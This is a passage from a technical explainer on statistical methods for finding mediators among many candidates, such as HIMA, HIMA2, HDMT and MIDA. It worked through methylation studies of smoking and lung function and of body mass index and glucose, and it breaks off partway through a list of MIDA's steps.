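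The lasso can select irrelevant variables even when all the candidates are independent. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2017) showed this in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*. As λ falls from a high value, variables enter the model one after another. If a fixed fraction of the candidates is relevant, some irrelevant ones enter before all the relevant ones have, however strong the effects are and even if the outcome contains no noise.

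The cause is again shrinkage. Suppose the coefficients of s relevant candidates have each shrunk by t. The residuals then contain t times the sum of these candidates, a remainder with standard deviation t√s. With n observations, an irrelevant candidate has a chance covariance with this remainder of about t√(s/n), and it enters the model if its covariance exceeds the penalty, which is roughly t. With 200 relevant candidates and 1,000 observations, the covariance has to be 2.2 times its typical size, and about one irrelevant candidate in 40 exceeds this threshold. The t cancels, so making every effect stronger does not help.

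With 5 relevant sites and 290 men, the covariance would have to be 7.6 times its typical size, which practically never happens. How serious the problem is for methylation therefore depends on whether a few sites carry the effect of smoking or hundreds each carry a little.

### Testing both paths, and what the veterans' data showed

HIMA's third step tests every site that still has a non-zero coefficient. In practice, as Lin explains, the software refits the outcome equation to these sites without a penalty and takes the p-value for each β from there. The p-value for α comes from an ordinary regression of the site on smoking. HIMA multiplies both by the number of selected sites, |S|, which is the Bonferroni correction, and takes the larger:

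Pₖ = max(|S| × p for αₖ, |S| × p for βₖ)

with any value above 1 set to 1. A site counts as a mediator if Pₖ is below 0.05, so both paths must be significant. If HIMA has selected 10 sites and one of them has p-values of 0.0001 for α and 0.004 for β, its Pₖ is 0.04.

In the veterans' data, the procedure found two mediators. The site cg05575921, in the gene *AHRR*, accounted for about 50% of the total effect of smoking on FEV1 and FVC, and 40% of the effect on their ratio. The site cg24859433 accounted for 16% of the effect on MMEF. An older method, which tests each site separately and corrects for all 486,000 tests, found no mediators.

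Both sites were already known to respond to smoking, and Zhang and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the method is valid. But the earlier findings concern α, the effect of smoking on methylation, and do not show that methylation at these sites affects the lungs. Earlier work had also described cg05575921 as a sensitive marker of smoking history.

A sensitive marker of smoking can look like a mediator if the study measures smoking imprecisely, and pack-years are a crude measure. Suppose that true smoking has a variance of 1 and lowers lung function directly. Reported smoking and methylation each equal true smoking plus an independent error with a variance of 0.25, and methylation has no effect on the lungs. Methylation still carries information about true smoking after the regression adjusts for reported smoking, so it gets a nonzero coefficient. The site then appears to mediate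 44% of the effect. A marker with no effect on the lungs could therefore produce estimates close to the 40% and 50% found for cg05575921.

### Testing on the data that chose the sites

Clark-Boucher and colleagues warn that refitting is likely to make HIMA's p-values for β too small. An ordinary p-value is calculated as if the researcher had chosen the variable before looking at the data, but HIMA selected these sites because they were strongly associated with the outcome in the same 290 men.

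Suppose that no site affects lung function and that the sites are independent. The 102 sites with the strongest chance associations will all have p-values below about 0.0002 in their one-site regressions, since 102/486,000 is about 0.0002. Multiplying these p-values by 102 to correct for the number of sites kept still leaves them at about 0.02 or below. This correction does not account for the 486,000 sites from which the 102 were selected. Correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.0000001.

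The test of α gives some protection against sites that smoking doesn't change, because the screen ignores α and so selection doesn't make them more likely to pass. It gives no protection against a site that smoking does change and that passes on the β side by luck. If smoking changes 1,000 sites that don't affect lung function, each has a chance of about 0.0002 of passing the screen, so the chance that at least one passes is around 20%, compared with a nominal error rate of 5%. MCP may then remove it.

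Perera and colleagues found no such excess in simulations. In 16 settings with 1,000 or 5,000 candidates, an average of 1.5% to 3.4% of HIMA's selections were false, below the intended 5%. But the simulated data contained only one candidate with a nonzero α and a zero β, so the simulations hardly tested for this kind of error. Methylation sites with this pattern may be common in a real study of smoking.

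The simplest remedy is to select the sites on one half of the data and test them on the other. With 290 men, that leaves 145 for each task, which would be too few to detect weak mediators. Someone studying a language model can avoid halving the sample by running the model on new prompts for the test.

### Ranking by β or by the product

The first step can also lose mediators, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because HIMA never tests a site it has screened out. A site with a strong α and a weak β is most at risk, because the ranking does not use α. A site with α = 0.5 and β = 0.06 has twice the indirect effect of a site with α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, but ranks far below it.

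In HIMA2, Perera and colleagues therefore rank sites by |αⱼβⱼ|, estimating both coefficients from regressions that each include a single site. They still keep 2n/log n sites. The second step uses a version of the lasso that gives a p-value for every remaining site, and the third uses a less conservative test.

How much the new ranking helps depends on the other sites being ranked. The table gives the approximate chance that a site passes the screen when the study has 1,042 people and the screen keeps 300 of 850,000 independent sites. The exposure, each site and the noise in the outcome have a standard deviation of one. In the last column, 1,000 of the sites have an α of 0.3 and no effect on the outcome.

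| True mediator | Ranked by β | Ranked by αβ | Ranked by αβ, with 1,000 sites that only respond to smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.3, β = 0.06 | 6% | 89% | 79% |
| α = 0.05, β = 0.15 | 90% | 58% | 28% |

Screening by the product retains the first mediator, because most competing sites have neither path and multiplying their two small chance estimates gives a very small number. The second mediator is harder to retain this way, because its small α lowers the product and is hard to estimate. Sites that smoking changes strongly make this worse, since a large α multiplied by a small error in β can exceed the product for a true mediator.

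The loss may not matter much within HIMA2. With 1,042 people, an α of 0.05 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the site would usually fail the later test of α anyway. Ranking by the product also makes the screen more likely to keep sites whose estimated α is large by chance. Selection then affects the p-values for α too, and HIMA2 loses the partial protection that HIMA had.

In the simulations, HIMA2 detected more of the true mediators than HIMA did. With 300 observations and 5,000 independent candidates, it found 80% of them, against 62% for HIMA. With 600 observations, the figures were 94% and 89%. But HIMA2 changes all three steps, so this comparison does not show how much the ranking contributed. Every true mediator in these simulations also had an α equal to its β, so the simulations did not include mediators with very different α and β, for which the choice of ranking matters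 most.

### A second cohort

Perera and colleagues then applied HIMA2 to a younger group from the CARDIA study, which enrolled 5,115 black and white men and women aged 18 to 30 in four American cities in 1985 and 1986. They used smoking in year 10, methylation at about 850,000 sites in year 15 and FEV1 in year 20, with 1,042 usable blood samples. They adjusted for the mix of cell types in the blood, technical differences between batches, and personal characteristics such as age, height and race.

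| Site | α (standard error) | β (standard error) | αβ | Estimated FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cg26331243 | −0.081 (0.016) | 0.084 (0.027) | −0.0067 | 0.035 |
| cg19862839 | −0.082 (0.024) | 0.059 (0.020) | −0.0049 | 0.040 |

HIMA2 selected these two sites, and HIMA selected only the first. At both sites, heavier smoking was associated with lower methylation, and lower methylation was associated with a lower FEV1. Perera and colleagues point out that the sites lie in genes that other research has linked to smoking or lung disease, which makes a role in the lungs plausible.

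The statistical evidence is weaker than the estimated FDRs suggest. The two β estimates are about three standard errors from zero. If none of the 850,000 sites affected FEV1, testing each site separately would still produce well over a thousand estimates that far from zero by chance. Neither site would pass a Bonferroni correction for all the sites on either path. Both pass in HIMA2 because it corrects only for the 300 or so sites kept by a screen that used the same data.

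The main finding from the veterans did not replicate in CARDIA. Smoking had a highly significant association with cg05575921, but the site had no significant association with FEV1 after adjusting for smoking. Perera and colleagues suggest that age may explain the difference. The CARDIA participants were 45 on average when they took the breathing test, compared with 74 for the veterans, and lung function varies less among younger people. The difference could also be due to a false positive among the 290 veterans, or to a marker effect that depends on how well each study measured smoking.

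Another study, *Epigenome-wide association study of lung function level and its change*, tested sites one at a time. It examined ten sites that earlier work had proposed as mediators between smoking and lung function, and nine had significant indirect effects in the SAPALDIA cohort. This replication rate is better, but a site that only marks smoking would replicate just as well as a mediator.

The same researchers also used Mendelian randomisation, which comes closer to an experiment on the mediator. Some people inherit genetic variants that raise or lower methylation at a particular site. If those variants are also associated with better or worse lung function, and affect the lungs in no other way, then methylation at that site probably affects lung function. The researchers could run this analysis for seven sites associated with lung function, and it supported a causal effect for five of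 them, which did not include cg05575921.

### One penalty for both paths

HIMA and HIMA2 apply their penalties only to β. Jérolon, Alarcon and colleagues (2024), in *Group lasso based selection for high-dimensional mediation analysis*, instead fit the mediator equations and the outcome equation together, and charge for the two coefficients of each candidate as a pair. With one exposure and each candidate in its own group, the penalty is

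λ Σₖ √(αₖ² + βₖ²)

This expression has a sharp corner only where both coefficients are zero, so the method either drops a candidate from both equations or keeps it in both. A weight sets how much the outcome equation counts relative to the mediator equations. The default is to try several weights, because no single value suits every problem.

A small change in the data can change which variables a lasso selects. Jérolon and colleagues therefore repeat the selection on many random subsamples, each time adjusting λ so that between n/2 and n candidates remain. They then rank the candidates by how often the method selected them and, for a continuous outcome, keep the top 2n/log n. The method should select a true mediator in most subsamples, and more often than a false one that it selects by chance.

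The paired penalty does not require both paths to be present. If β is zero, the penalty is λ|α|, and a strong response to the exposure can be enough to keep a candidate. Jérolon and colleagues accept such false positives at this stage because a second step estimates and tests each survivor's indirect effect, correcting for the number of survivors. That step uses the same observations as the selection, so the problem of overconfident p-values remains.

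## How many selected mediators are false: a benchmark and the Taiwan Biobank

A candidate can fail to mediate in three ways. The exposure may change the candidate, but the candidate has no effect on the outcome (only β is zero). The candidate may affect the outcome without responding to the exposure (only α is zero). Or both coefficients may be zero. The hypothesis that a candidate does not mediate covers all three cases, so statisticians call it a composite null.

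HIMA and its successors use the larger of the p-values for α and β, a rule called the joint significance test. At a threshold of 0.05, its false positive rate depends on which coefficients are zero. If α is zero and β is so large that its test is always significant, the candidate passes whenever the test of α gives a false positive, which is 5% of the time. If both coefficients are zero, the candidate passes only when both tests give false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of this is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

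A researcher who treats the larger p-value as an ordinary one assumes a 5% error rate in every case. When nearly all candidates have neither path, this overstates the number of false positives by a factor of up to 20, or up to 1,000 at a threshold of 0.001. The test is still valid, but it misses many mediators that the data could support.

### Estimating how many candidates lack each path

A method called HDMT (high-dimensional mediation testing) corrects for this by estimating how many candidates fall into each case. As Lin derives, the expected number of non-mediators that pass a threshold t is approximately

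m × [(π₁₀ + π₀₁)t + π₀₀t²]

where m is the number of candidates, π₁₀ is the share with only a non-zero α, π₀₁ the share with only a non-zero β, and π₀₀ the share with neither. Dividing this number by the number of candidates that actually pass gives an estimate of the false discovery rate (FDR). The researcher then uses the largest t for which the estimate is at most 5%.

Suppose 5,000 candidates include 20 mediators, 50 candidates with only an α, 50 with only a β, and 4,880 with neither, and 20 candidates have both p-values below 0.01. The ordinary calculation gives 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 expected false positives, more than the 20 that passed, so the researcher could not claim any of them as mediators. The mixture formula gives 100 × 0.01 + 4,880 × 0.0001, or about 1.5 expected false positives, for an estimated FDR of about 7%.

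The shares have to be estimated from the data. If α is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so half of such p-values exceed 0.5. In the example, about 2,465 p-values for α would exceed 0.5, which implies that α is zero for about 4,930 candidates. If neither path exists, both p-values exceed 0.5 a quarter of the time, so about 1,220 such pairs imply 4,880 candidates with neither path. Subtracting gives 50 candidates with only a β. *Factor-Adjusted Multiple Testing for High-Dimensional Individual Mediation Effects* (2026), which also builds a mixture null, states the assumption behind this type of estimate: most large p-values come from true nulls and are uniformly distributed.

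The last subtraction can be imprecise because it takes one large, noisy number from another. With 5,000 candidates and a cut at 0.5, the estimate of 50 has a standard error of about 100. With 860,000 candidates in the same proportions, the estimate would be 8,600 with a standard error of about 1,300, which is precise enough to be useful.

The gain from HDMT depends on the data. In *HDMT*, a guide to the software, Dai and Wang (2022) use an example from prostate tumours in which the exposure is a genetic variant, the mediator is methylation and the outcome is the activity of a gene. In a random tenth of 69,602 pairs of p-values, they estimate that 49.7% have neither path, 42.7% have only a β and 3.4% have only an α, which leaves about 4% as mediators. At a threshold of 0.05, the formula then gives an expected 2.4% of all pairs passing falsely, instead of 5%. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce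 the ratio of these two rates much further, because so many candidates have one real path.

The formula also assumes that a real path always passes its own test. In small samples, real paths often fail the test, so the formula overestimates the number of false positives. HDMT therefore has a more exact version that estimates the power of these tests from the observed p-values.

### A p-value for every survivor

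HDMT needs p-values for both paths of every candidate. HIMA's penalised regression provides them only for the candidates it keeps, and HIMA sets the p-value for β to 1 for the rest, as Perera and colleagues point out. HIMA2 therefore uses the debiased lasso, which starts from the ordinary lasso estimates and adds a correction:

β̃ₖ = β̂ₖ + (1/n) wₖᵀMᵀ(Y − Mβ̂)

Here β̂ contains the lasso estimates, M is the table of surviving candidates after adjustment for the exposure and other covariates, and Y − Mβ̂ is the part of the outcome that the lasso does not explain. The weights wₖ isolate the part of candidate k that the other candidates do not predict.

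For a single standardised candidate, the weight is 1. With a penalty of 0.1, the lasso reduces a coefficient of 0.30 to 0.20. The candidate still has a covariance of 0.10 with the residuals, and adding this back restores 0.30. The lasso sets a coefficient of 0.08 to zero, and the correction restores it to 0.08. After the correction, no estimate is exactly zero, so selection depends on the test instead of the regression. In large samples, under suitable conditions, the corrected estimates are approximately normal, which gives each one a standard error and a p-value.

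If the weights came from the exact inverse of the candidates' covariance matrix, the formula would return the ordinary regression estimates. With about 105 surviving candidates and 300 people, those estimates exist but are noisy. The debiased lasso instead finds the weights by running a lasso regression of each candidate on all the others, which reduces the noise but leaves a small bias.

HIMA2 then applies HDMT to the candidates that pass its screen. The two steps are poorly matched because HDMT estimates the number of nulls from the large p-values, and a screen that ranks candidates by αβ has already removed most candidates with large p-values. About 0.25% of the candidates with neither path have both one-at-a-time p-values below 0.05 by chance, and practically all of these pass the screen. If the screen keeps 105 of 5,000 independent candidates, or 2.1%, they make up roughly one in eight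 of the nulls that pass, up from one in 400 before screening. If it keeps 105 of 1,000, they make up about one in 40.

This may explain why HIMA2's false discovery rate rose from 1.1% with 1,000 candidates to 6.3% with 5,000 in simulations by Perera and colleagues, which used 300 observations and independent candidates. The excess over the intended 5% is small, but the screen is far more selective in a study with 850,000 sites than in either simulation.

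Xu and Chan (2026), in *Two-stage Adaptive Testing of Large-scale Mediation Hypotheses*, avoid the problem by converting each candidate's two p-values into another pair that is independent in large samples. The researcher screens on the first, which tests whether the candidate has neither path. The second tests for mediation, and because it is independent of the first, the screen does not distort it. Xu and Chan prove that this controls the FDR in large samples, whatever rule the researcher uses to set the screening threshold.

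### Five mediators among thousands of candidates

Lin compared four procedures. HDMA, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, resembles HIMA but uses the debiased lasso. Lin's own combination, HDMTS, applies HDMT to every candidate separately and then runs a stepwise regression on those that pass.

| Method | Ranking in the screen | Outcome equation | Treatment of the larger p-value | Error control |
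|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIMA | β | MCP, then refitting | As an ordinary p-value | Bonferroni, 5% |
| HDMA | β | Debiased lasso | As an ordinary p-value | FDR, 5% |
| HIMA2 | αβ | Debiased lasso | Mixture null | FDR, 5% |
| HDMTS | HDMT on all candidates | Stepwise regression | Mixture null | FDR, 5% |

The stepwise regression adds and drops variables to minimise the Akaike information criterion, which measures lack of fit and adds a penalty of two units for each coefficient. This rule is lenient because a variable with no effect improves the fit by more than two units about 16% of the time. HDMTS also drops the least significant variables until collinearity is moderate.

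The simulated data follow the design of Perera and colleagues. The first five candidates are mediators, and each has equal α and β, with values of 0.20, 0.25, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35. Their indirect effects add up to 0.34, and the direct effect is 0.5. Candidate 6 has a β of 0.10 and no α, candidate 7 has an α of 0.10 and no β, and the rest have neither. Each data set has 1,000 or 5,000 candidates and 300 or 600 people. The errors of neighbouring candidates have a correlation ρ of 0, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and the correlation falls with distance, to ρ² for candidates two places apart and ρ³ for three. Lin generated 1,000 data sets for each of the 16 combinations of these settings, then repeated this with α or β reduced to a half or a third of its value.

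With the original coefficients, HIMA and HDMA kept the average share of false discoveries below 5% in every setting. HIMA2 did so except when there were many candidates per person and their errors were independent. HDMTS exceeded 5% modestly, most clearly at a correlation of 0.50, but found the most mediators at correlations of 0.25 and 0.50. Its power fell substantially at 0.75 because the stepwise regression could no longer separate mediators from neighbouring candidates.

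Perera and colleagues ran the same 16 combinations 500 times each. With 300 people and 5,000 candidates, the results differed widely. In each cell, the first figure is the share of the five mediators that were found and the second is the false discovery rate.

| Correlation of neighbours | HIMA | HIMA2 | HDMA, no correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62%, 3.2% | 80%, 6.3% | 77%, 30% |
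| 0.25 | 65%, 3.2% | 81%, 5.7% | 82%, 27% |
| 0.50 | 64%, 3.4% | 76%, 3.5% | 81%, 25% |
| 0.75 | 52%, 3.1% | 64%, 1.0% | 79%, 17% |

Perera and colleagues ran HDMA without correcting for the number of tests, and up to 30% of the mediators it selected were false. When Lin ran it with a 5% false discovery rate (FDR) threshold, the false share stayed below 5%. HDMA's debiased lasso does not limit false discoveries by itself, so researchers have to add the correction.

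The methods also underestimate the mediators' effects. In the setting with 300 people and 5,000 independent candidates, the strongest mediator has an indirect effect of 0.1225. The average estimate was too low by 0.025 with HIMA2, 0.045 with HIMA and 0.052 with HDMA, or by 20% to 43%. Perera and colleagues nevertheless call HIMA and HIMA2 unbiased. Lin found a similar shortfall for HIMA and HDMA, and suggests that HDMA's estimates are low because its screen ranks candidates by β alone and so discards some true mediators.

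Low false discovery figures can be misleading when signals are weak. Lin counts the share of false discoveries as zero whenever a method selects nothing, which happened much more often with weak signals and few people. A method that selects nothing in 80% of data sets, and whose selections are half false in the rest, would average 10%. In several of these settings HDMTS selected at least one mediator more often than the other methods did, which partly explains its higher figures.

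### How a neighbour becomes a false mediator

Lin attributes the false discoveries of HDMTS to signal leaking from mediators to correlated candidates. HDMT tests each candidate separately, so a candidate correlated with a mediator picks up part of the mediator's association with the outcome. The table uses the simulated coefficients to show the size of this leak, giving the β that a one-at-a-time regression would estimate in a very large sample.

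| Correlation of neighbours | Candidate 3, a mediator with a true β of 0.15 | Candidate 7, with a true β of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

At a correlation of 0.50, candidate 7 appears to affect the outcome as strongly as the first mediator really does. It also has a real α of 0.10, which is 3.5 standard errors from zero with 600 people, so it can pass both tests. Candidates 8 onward also pick up some β from the mediators, but their α is zero, so the test of α still excludes most of them. If HDMTS selects all five mediators and candidate 7, one selection in six is false. An average of 10% false selections could therefore come largely from this one candidate. With thousands of such sites in real data, correlation with the mediators could produce many more false selections.

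The same calculation explains why moderate correlation helps HDMTS. Candidate 3 is the weakest mediator, but at a correlation of 0.50 it seems almost four times as strong as it is. This depends on the mediators sitting side by side and all raising the outcome, which favours the method. If candidates 2 and 4 lowered the outcome instead, the apparent β of candidate 3 would drop from 0.58 to 0.025, and HDMT would probably miss it. Lin also tried dividing the candidates into separate blocks of 100, which is closer to real methylation, and the comparison between methods hardly changed.

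When Lin halved every α, HDMTS had the highest power and generally kept its false discoveries at the intended level. When Lin halved every β instead, it again had the highest power, but 5% to 10% of its discoveries were false on average, and 4% to 12% when β was a third of its original size. Lin argues that a weaker β makes it harder for the stepwise regression to retain the true mediators, whereas α does not enter that regression. The design suggests another reason, which is that halving α leaves candidate 7 with an α of only 0.05, at most 1.7 standard errors from zero. Candidate 7 then usually fails the test of α, which removes the main source of false discoveries.

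### Body mass index and glucose in Taiwan

Lin then applied the four methods to the Taiwan Biobank's data on body mass index, methylation and fasting glucose. Of 2,474 randomly chosen participants, Lin excluded 102 with diabetes, whose medication might affect the results, and 6 whose recorded sex did not match their DNA. The analysis of the remaining 2,366 adjusted for age, sex, smoking, alcohol, exercise, education and the mix of immune cells in the blood.

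HDMA selected seven sites, HIMA three, HDMTS two and HIMA2 one. The table gives each estimated indirect effect, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre for each additional unit of body mass index.

| Site and gene | HDMA | HIMA | HDMTS | HIMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cg19693031, *TXNIP* | 0.070 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| cg21291385, *MRPS6* | 0.026 | 0.024 | – | – |
| cg04816311, *C7orf50* | – | 0.033 | 0.065 | – |
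| Five other sites | 0.014 to 0.109 | – | – | – |

Only cg19693031 appears on every list, and its largest estimate is almost twice its smallest. Adding up each column gives a total indirect effect of 0.09 for HIMA2, 0.12 for HIMA, 0.19 for HDMTS and 0.38 for HDMA. The estimate of how much of body weight's effect passes through methylation therefore varies about fourfold depending on the software.

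The order of the methods also differs from the simulations, where HDMTS generally had the highest power. Here it selected fewer sites than HIMA, the most cautious method. HDMT passed 73 sites, and the later steps removed all but two. HIMA2 and HDMA use the same kind of penalised regression, and HIMA2's test is less strict, so the gap between one site and seven probably comes from the screen. HIMA2 ranks sites by αβ and HDMA by β, so different sites reach the regression.

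Because the four lists differ, at most one can be both complete and free of errors. Nobody knows which sites mediate, so the disagreement can't show which method is wrong. HIMA2 may have missed seven mediators, or HDMA may have selected six false ones. All eight sites could also be false mediators, because the methods were applied to the same participants and make the same assumptions about confounding.

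The agreement on cg19693031 is weaker evidence than it seems. *TXNIP* is involved in glucose metabolism, and earlier studies had linked low methylation at this site to high glucose. But one study that Lin cites for this link, *Interaction between a diabetes-related methylation site (TXNIP cg19693031) and variant (GLUT1 rs841853)* (Tsai, Shen and colleagues, 2022), also used Taiwan Biobank data, so it is not an independent replication.

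The effect may also run the other way. *Additive and Interactive Genetically Contextual Effects of HbA1c on cg19693031 Methylation*, a study of African American adults, describes the site as losing methylation in response to sustained high blood sugar. All four methods could still select the site if glucose changes methylation in this way. Suppose that one unit of exposure raises the outcome by 0.5, that one unit of the outcome lowers methylation by 0.6, and that the outcome and methylation each have a residual variance of 1. The regressions would give an α of −0.30 and a β of −0.44, and the site would appear to mediate 26% of the effect although it mediates none. Running more methods on the same data cannot expose this error, because they all estimate the same two associations.

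### Other data, other rankings

In 2023, Clark-Boucher and colleagues compared an overlapping set of methods on harder simulated data. Of the 2,000 candidates, 20 were mediators, 60 had only an α and 60 had only a β. The correlations between candidates came from real methylation measurements. With 2,500 people and each method's cutoff set to keep false discoveries below 10%, the best method was BSLMM, a Bayesian model that assumes most effects are small and a few are larger. It found 45% of the mediators on average, and HDMA came second with about a third.

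These figures are much lower than the 80% or so in the earlier table, even though there are eight times as many people. One reason is that Clark-Boucher and colleagues drew the coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero, so some mediators have effects too small for any method to detect. When they gave every candidate at least a small effect, BSLMM went from best to worst. In the setting with 1,000 people and a weak overall indirect effect, HIMA did best but found only 9% of the stronger mediators.

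They also tested whether methylation mediates the effect of low education on average blood glucose in 963 Americans. They first reduced 402,339 methylation sites to the 2,000 most strongly associated with education. HIMA selected 3 of these, HDMA 11 and BSLMM 3, while two other penalised regressions selected 3 and 141. Testing the sites one at a time found none at an FDR of 10%. The estimated share of the effect that passes through methylation ranged from zero to 100% across methods.

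Clark-Boucher and colleagues report that at least two methods selected 11 of the sites. This overlap is weak corroboration, because the 11 sites are HDMA's list and the other regression kept all 141 sites that a further screen had passed to it. BSLMM, which examined all 2,000 sites, selected three that no other method did. Clark-Boucher and colleagues advise caution when methods disagree this much.

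Hoffman, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Methods for High-Dimensional Mediation in Metabolomics Data*, tested HIMA and HDMA on simulated measurements of metabolites, the small molecules in blood or tissue. They also tested a simpler approach, meet-in-the-middle, which looks for metabolites associated with both the exposure and the outcome. The simulations had 200 to 600 candidate metabolites, of which 2%, 5% or 10% were mediators. Depending on the setting, the methods found from under 25% to all of the mediators, and they did best with large samples, strong effects and few candidates. The methods rejected over 90% of the non-mediators in every setting.

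This last figure is compatible with lists that are mostly wrong, although Hoffman and colleagues take it as a sign that the selected metabolites are reliable. If 12 of 600 candidates are mediators, a method that rejects 90% of the other 588 still selects about 59 of them, so at least 83% of its selections would be false. Even at 97%, the lowest figure for meet-in-the-middle, it would select about 18 false candidates and at most 12 true ones.

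They recommend running both HIMA and meet-in-the-middle and concentrating on the metabolites that both select. This removes errors peculiar to one method. But both methods use the same measurements, so a metabolite that correlates with the outcome by chance in the sample will tend to appear on both lists. Fan and colleagues instead intersected lists made from separate halves of the sample.

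## Mediators that affect one another when the causal graph is unknown

HIMA and most of its successors estimate every β in one outcome equation, where a mediator that acts only through another one gets a coefficient of zero. Suppose that the exposure raises M₁ by 0.5 per unit, M₁ raises M₂ by 0.8 per unit, and M₂ raises the outcome by 0.5 per unit:

M₁ = 0.5X + e₁

M₂ = 0.8M₁ + e₂

Y = 0.5M₂ + e₃

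The exposure and the errors are independent, each with variance 1. The exposure's whole effect, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, passes through both mediators in turn. In a very large sample, a researcher would find the following.

| | M₁ | M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Coefficient in a regression on X and this mediator alone | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient in the joint regression | 0 | 0.5 |
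| Change in Y when someone raises the mediator by one unit | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Marginal screening keeps both mediators. With 300 people and 5,000 unrelated candidates, the largest chance correlation would be only about 0.22. The joint regression gives M₁ a coefficient of zero because M₁ adds no information about the outcome once M₂ is known. A penalised regression will therefore usually drop M₁, even though raising it by one unit raises M₂ by 0.8 and therefore Y by 0.4.

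Both numbers for M₁ are correct, but they measure different effects. The zero is the change in Y when M₁ rises and M₂ stays fixed, and the 0.4 is the change when M₂ is free to respond. A variable can therefore have a coefficient of zero in the regression even though changing it would change Y. Someone looking for a drug target usually wants the second kind of effect. Patching an activation in a language model also measures this kind, as long as the later layers compute as usual.

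In this chain, the one-at-a-time regressions happen to give the effects of changing each mediator. They no longer do if M₁ also raises Y directly, by 0.3. Changing M₂ still moves Y by 0.5, but the regression on X and M₂ alone gives 0.65, because M₁ raises both M₂ and Y. For M₁, the one-at-a-time regression still gives the correct effect, 0.7, while the joint regression gives 0.3. The right regression for each mediator includes the variables that cause it and leaves out the variables it affects, so the researcher has to know which mediators affect which.

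New methods still use the joint product. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Many-to-many-to-many Mediation Analysis*, study how the thickness of 202 brain regions might mediate the effects of 688 genetic variants on eleven cognitive and diagnostic outcomes. They define the effect through each region as α times its joint β, and their causal graph has no arrows between regions. If decline in one region damages another, this product can be zero for the first region.

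The sum of the products is safer to interpret than each product alone. In the chain, the sum is 0 + 0.2, the correct effect through the two mediators together. Hoffman and colleagues therefore treat the total indirect effect as meaningful when metabolites are correlated, but not the effect through each one. In their simulations with correlated metabolites, however, HIMA and HDMA tended to underestimate the total, especially when there were more candidate mediators than people.

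### A non-mediator that passes both tests

Now add a third candidate to the original chain. The exposure raises M₃ by 0.5, and M₃ has no effect on anything. A hidden variable U, also with variance 1, raises both M₃ and the outcome:

M₃ = 0.5X + U + e₄

Y = 0.5M₂ + 0.5U + e₃

The joint regression gives M₃ a coefficient of 0.25, because M₃ carries information about U. With 300 people, the estimates of α and β for M₃ would both be about six standard errors from zero, so M₃ would usually pass a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 candidates. The estimated indirect effect is 0.125 for M₃ and zero for M₁. A researcher who trusted the regression would therefore ignore M₁ and try to change M₃, even though changing M₃ has no effect on the outcome and changing M₁ does.

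Measuring the common cause solves the problem only if the exposure does not affect it. Suppose that X raises a measured variable L by 0.5, and that L raises both the mediator and the outcome:

M = 0.4X + 0.8L + e₁

Y = 0.2M + 0.5L + e₂

Changing X by one unit changes M by 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the true indirect effect through M is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Leaving L out of both regressions inflates β to 0.44 and the indirect effect to 0.36. Adding L to both, as one would with age or sex, gives the correct β but cuts α to 0.4, because it removes the part of the exposure's effect on M that passes through L. This lowers the estimated indirect effect to 0.08. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* also notes that ignoring such a variable leaves confounding in place, while adjusting for it in the ordinary way creates a different problem.

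In *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, the exposure is resuscitation by a bystander, and the mediator is the return of a pulse before the patient reaches hospital. The heart's initial rhythm is an obvious variable to adjust for, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it. The paper therefore treats its rhythm-adjusted results as a conservative lower bound.

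In the linear example, including L in the outcome equation and leaving it out of the mediator equation gives the correct answer. This works only if the researcher knows that L affects M and not the reverse. With many candidates, any mediator that affects both another mediator and the outcome has the same role as L. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of GABA and glutamic acid, two closely linked metabolites that an exposure may change together.

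Without linearity, data on people are not enough to identify the indirect effect through M unless stronger assumptions are made. This effect compares outcomes when M alone takes its exposed value. That value of M depends on the exposed value of L, but L's own route to the outcome must keep the unexposed value, and no person has both values of L at once. Statisticians call L a "recanting witness". Patching avoids this problem because L keeps its original value in the patched run.

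Some statisticians estimate a different quantity, the interventional indirect effect, which is defined by replacing each person's own mediator value with a random draw from people who have the same covariates and a chosen level of exposure. They can estimate it even when the exposure changes a confounder, if they have measured that confounder. *Non-linear Mediation Analysis with High-dimensional Mediators whose Causal Structure is Unknown* (2020) extends this approach to many mediators in an unknown order.

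This removes the need for a graph, but it does not give the effect of changing M₁ in the chain. The formula for several mediators in *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* draws each mediator separately. Drawing M₁ from a different exposure group therefore leaves the distribution of M₂ unchanged, so the interventional effect through M₁ is zero and the effect through M₂ is the whole 0.2. The products from the joint regression have the same values.

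### Averaging over the graphs that fit the data

In *Inference for Individual Mediation Effects and Interventional Effects*, Chakrabortty, Nandy and Li (2018) aim to estimate what happens when one mediator changes and the others respond. They define a mediator's effect as the part of the exposure's total effect that holding the mediator fixed would remove. In a linear model, this equals the exposure's total effect on the mediator times the mediator's total effect on the outcome. In the chain, this is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for M₁ and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for M₂. These add up to twice the exposure's total effect because the same path runs through both mediators.

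To estimate a mediator's total effect on the outcome, regress the outcome on the mediator, the exposure and the mediator's direct causes. These direct causes are unknown, and can be inferred from data only in part. For example, if the mediators M₁ and M₂ are correlated, either could cause the other. Among three variables, A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are independent once B is known. Only A → B ← C can be distinguished from the others, because it implies that A and C are independent until B is known. Graphs that imply the same independences form an equivalence class, and an algorithm can at best find the class.

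The method, called MIDA, has four steps:

1. Regress each candidate on the exposure and keep the residuals.
2. Use a search algorithm on the residuals to find the equivalence class that fits best, with a penalty for each arrow.
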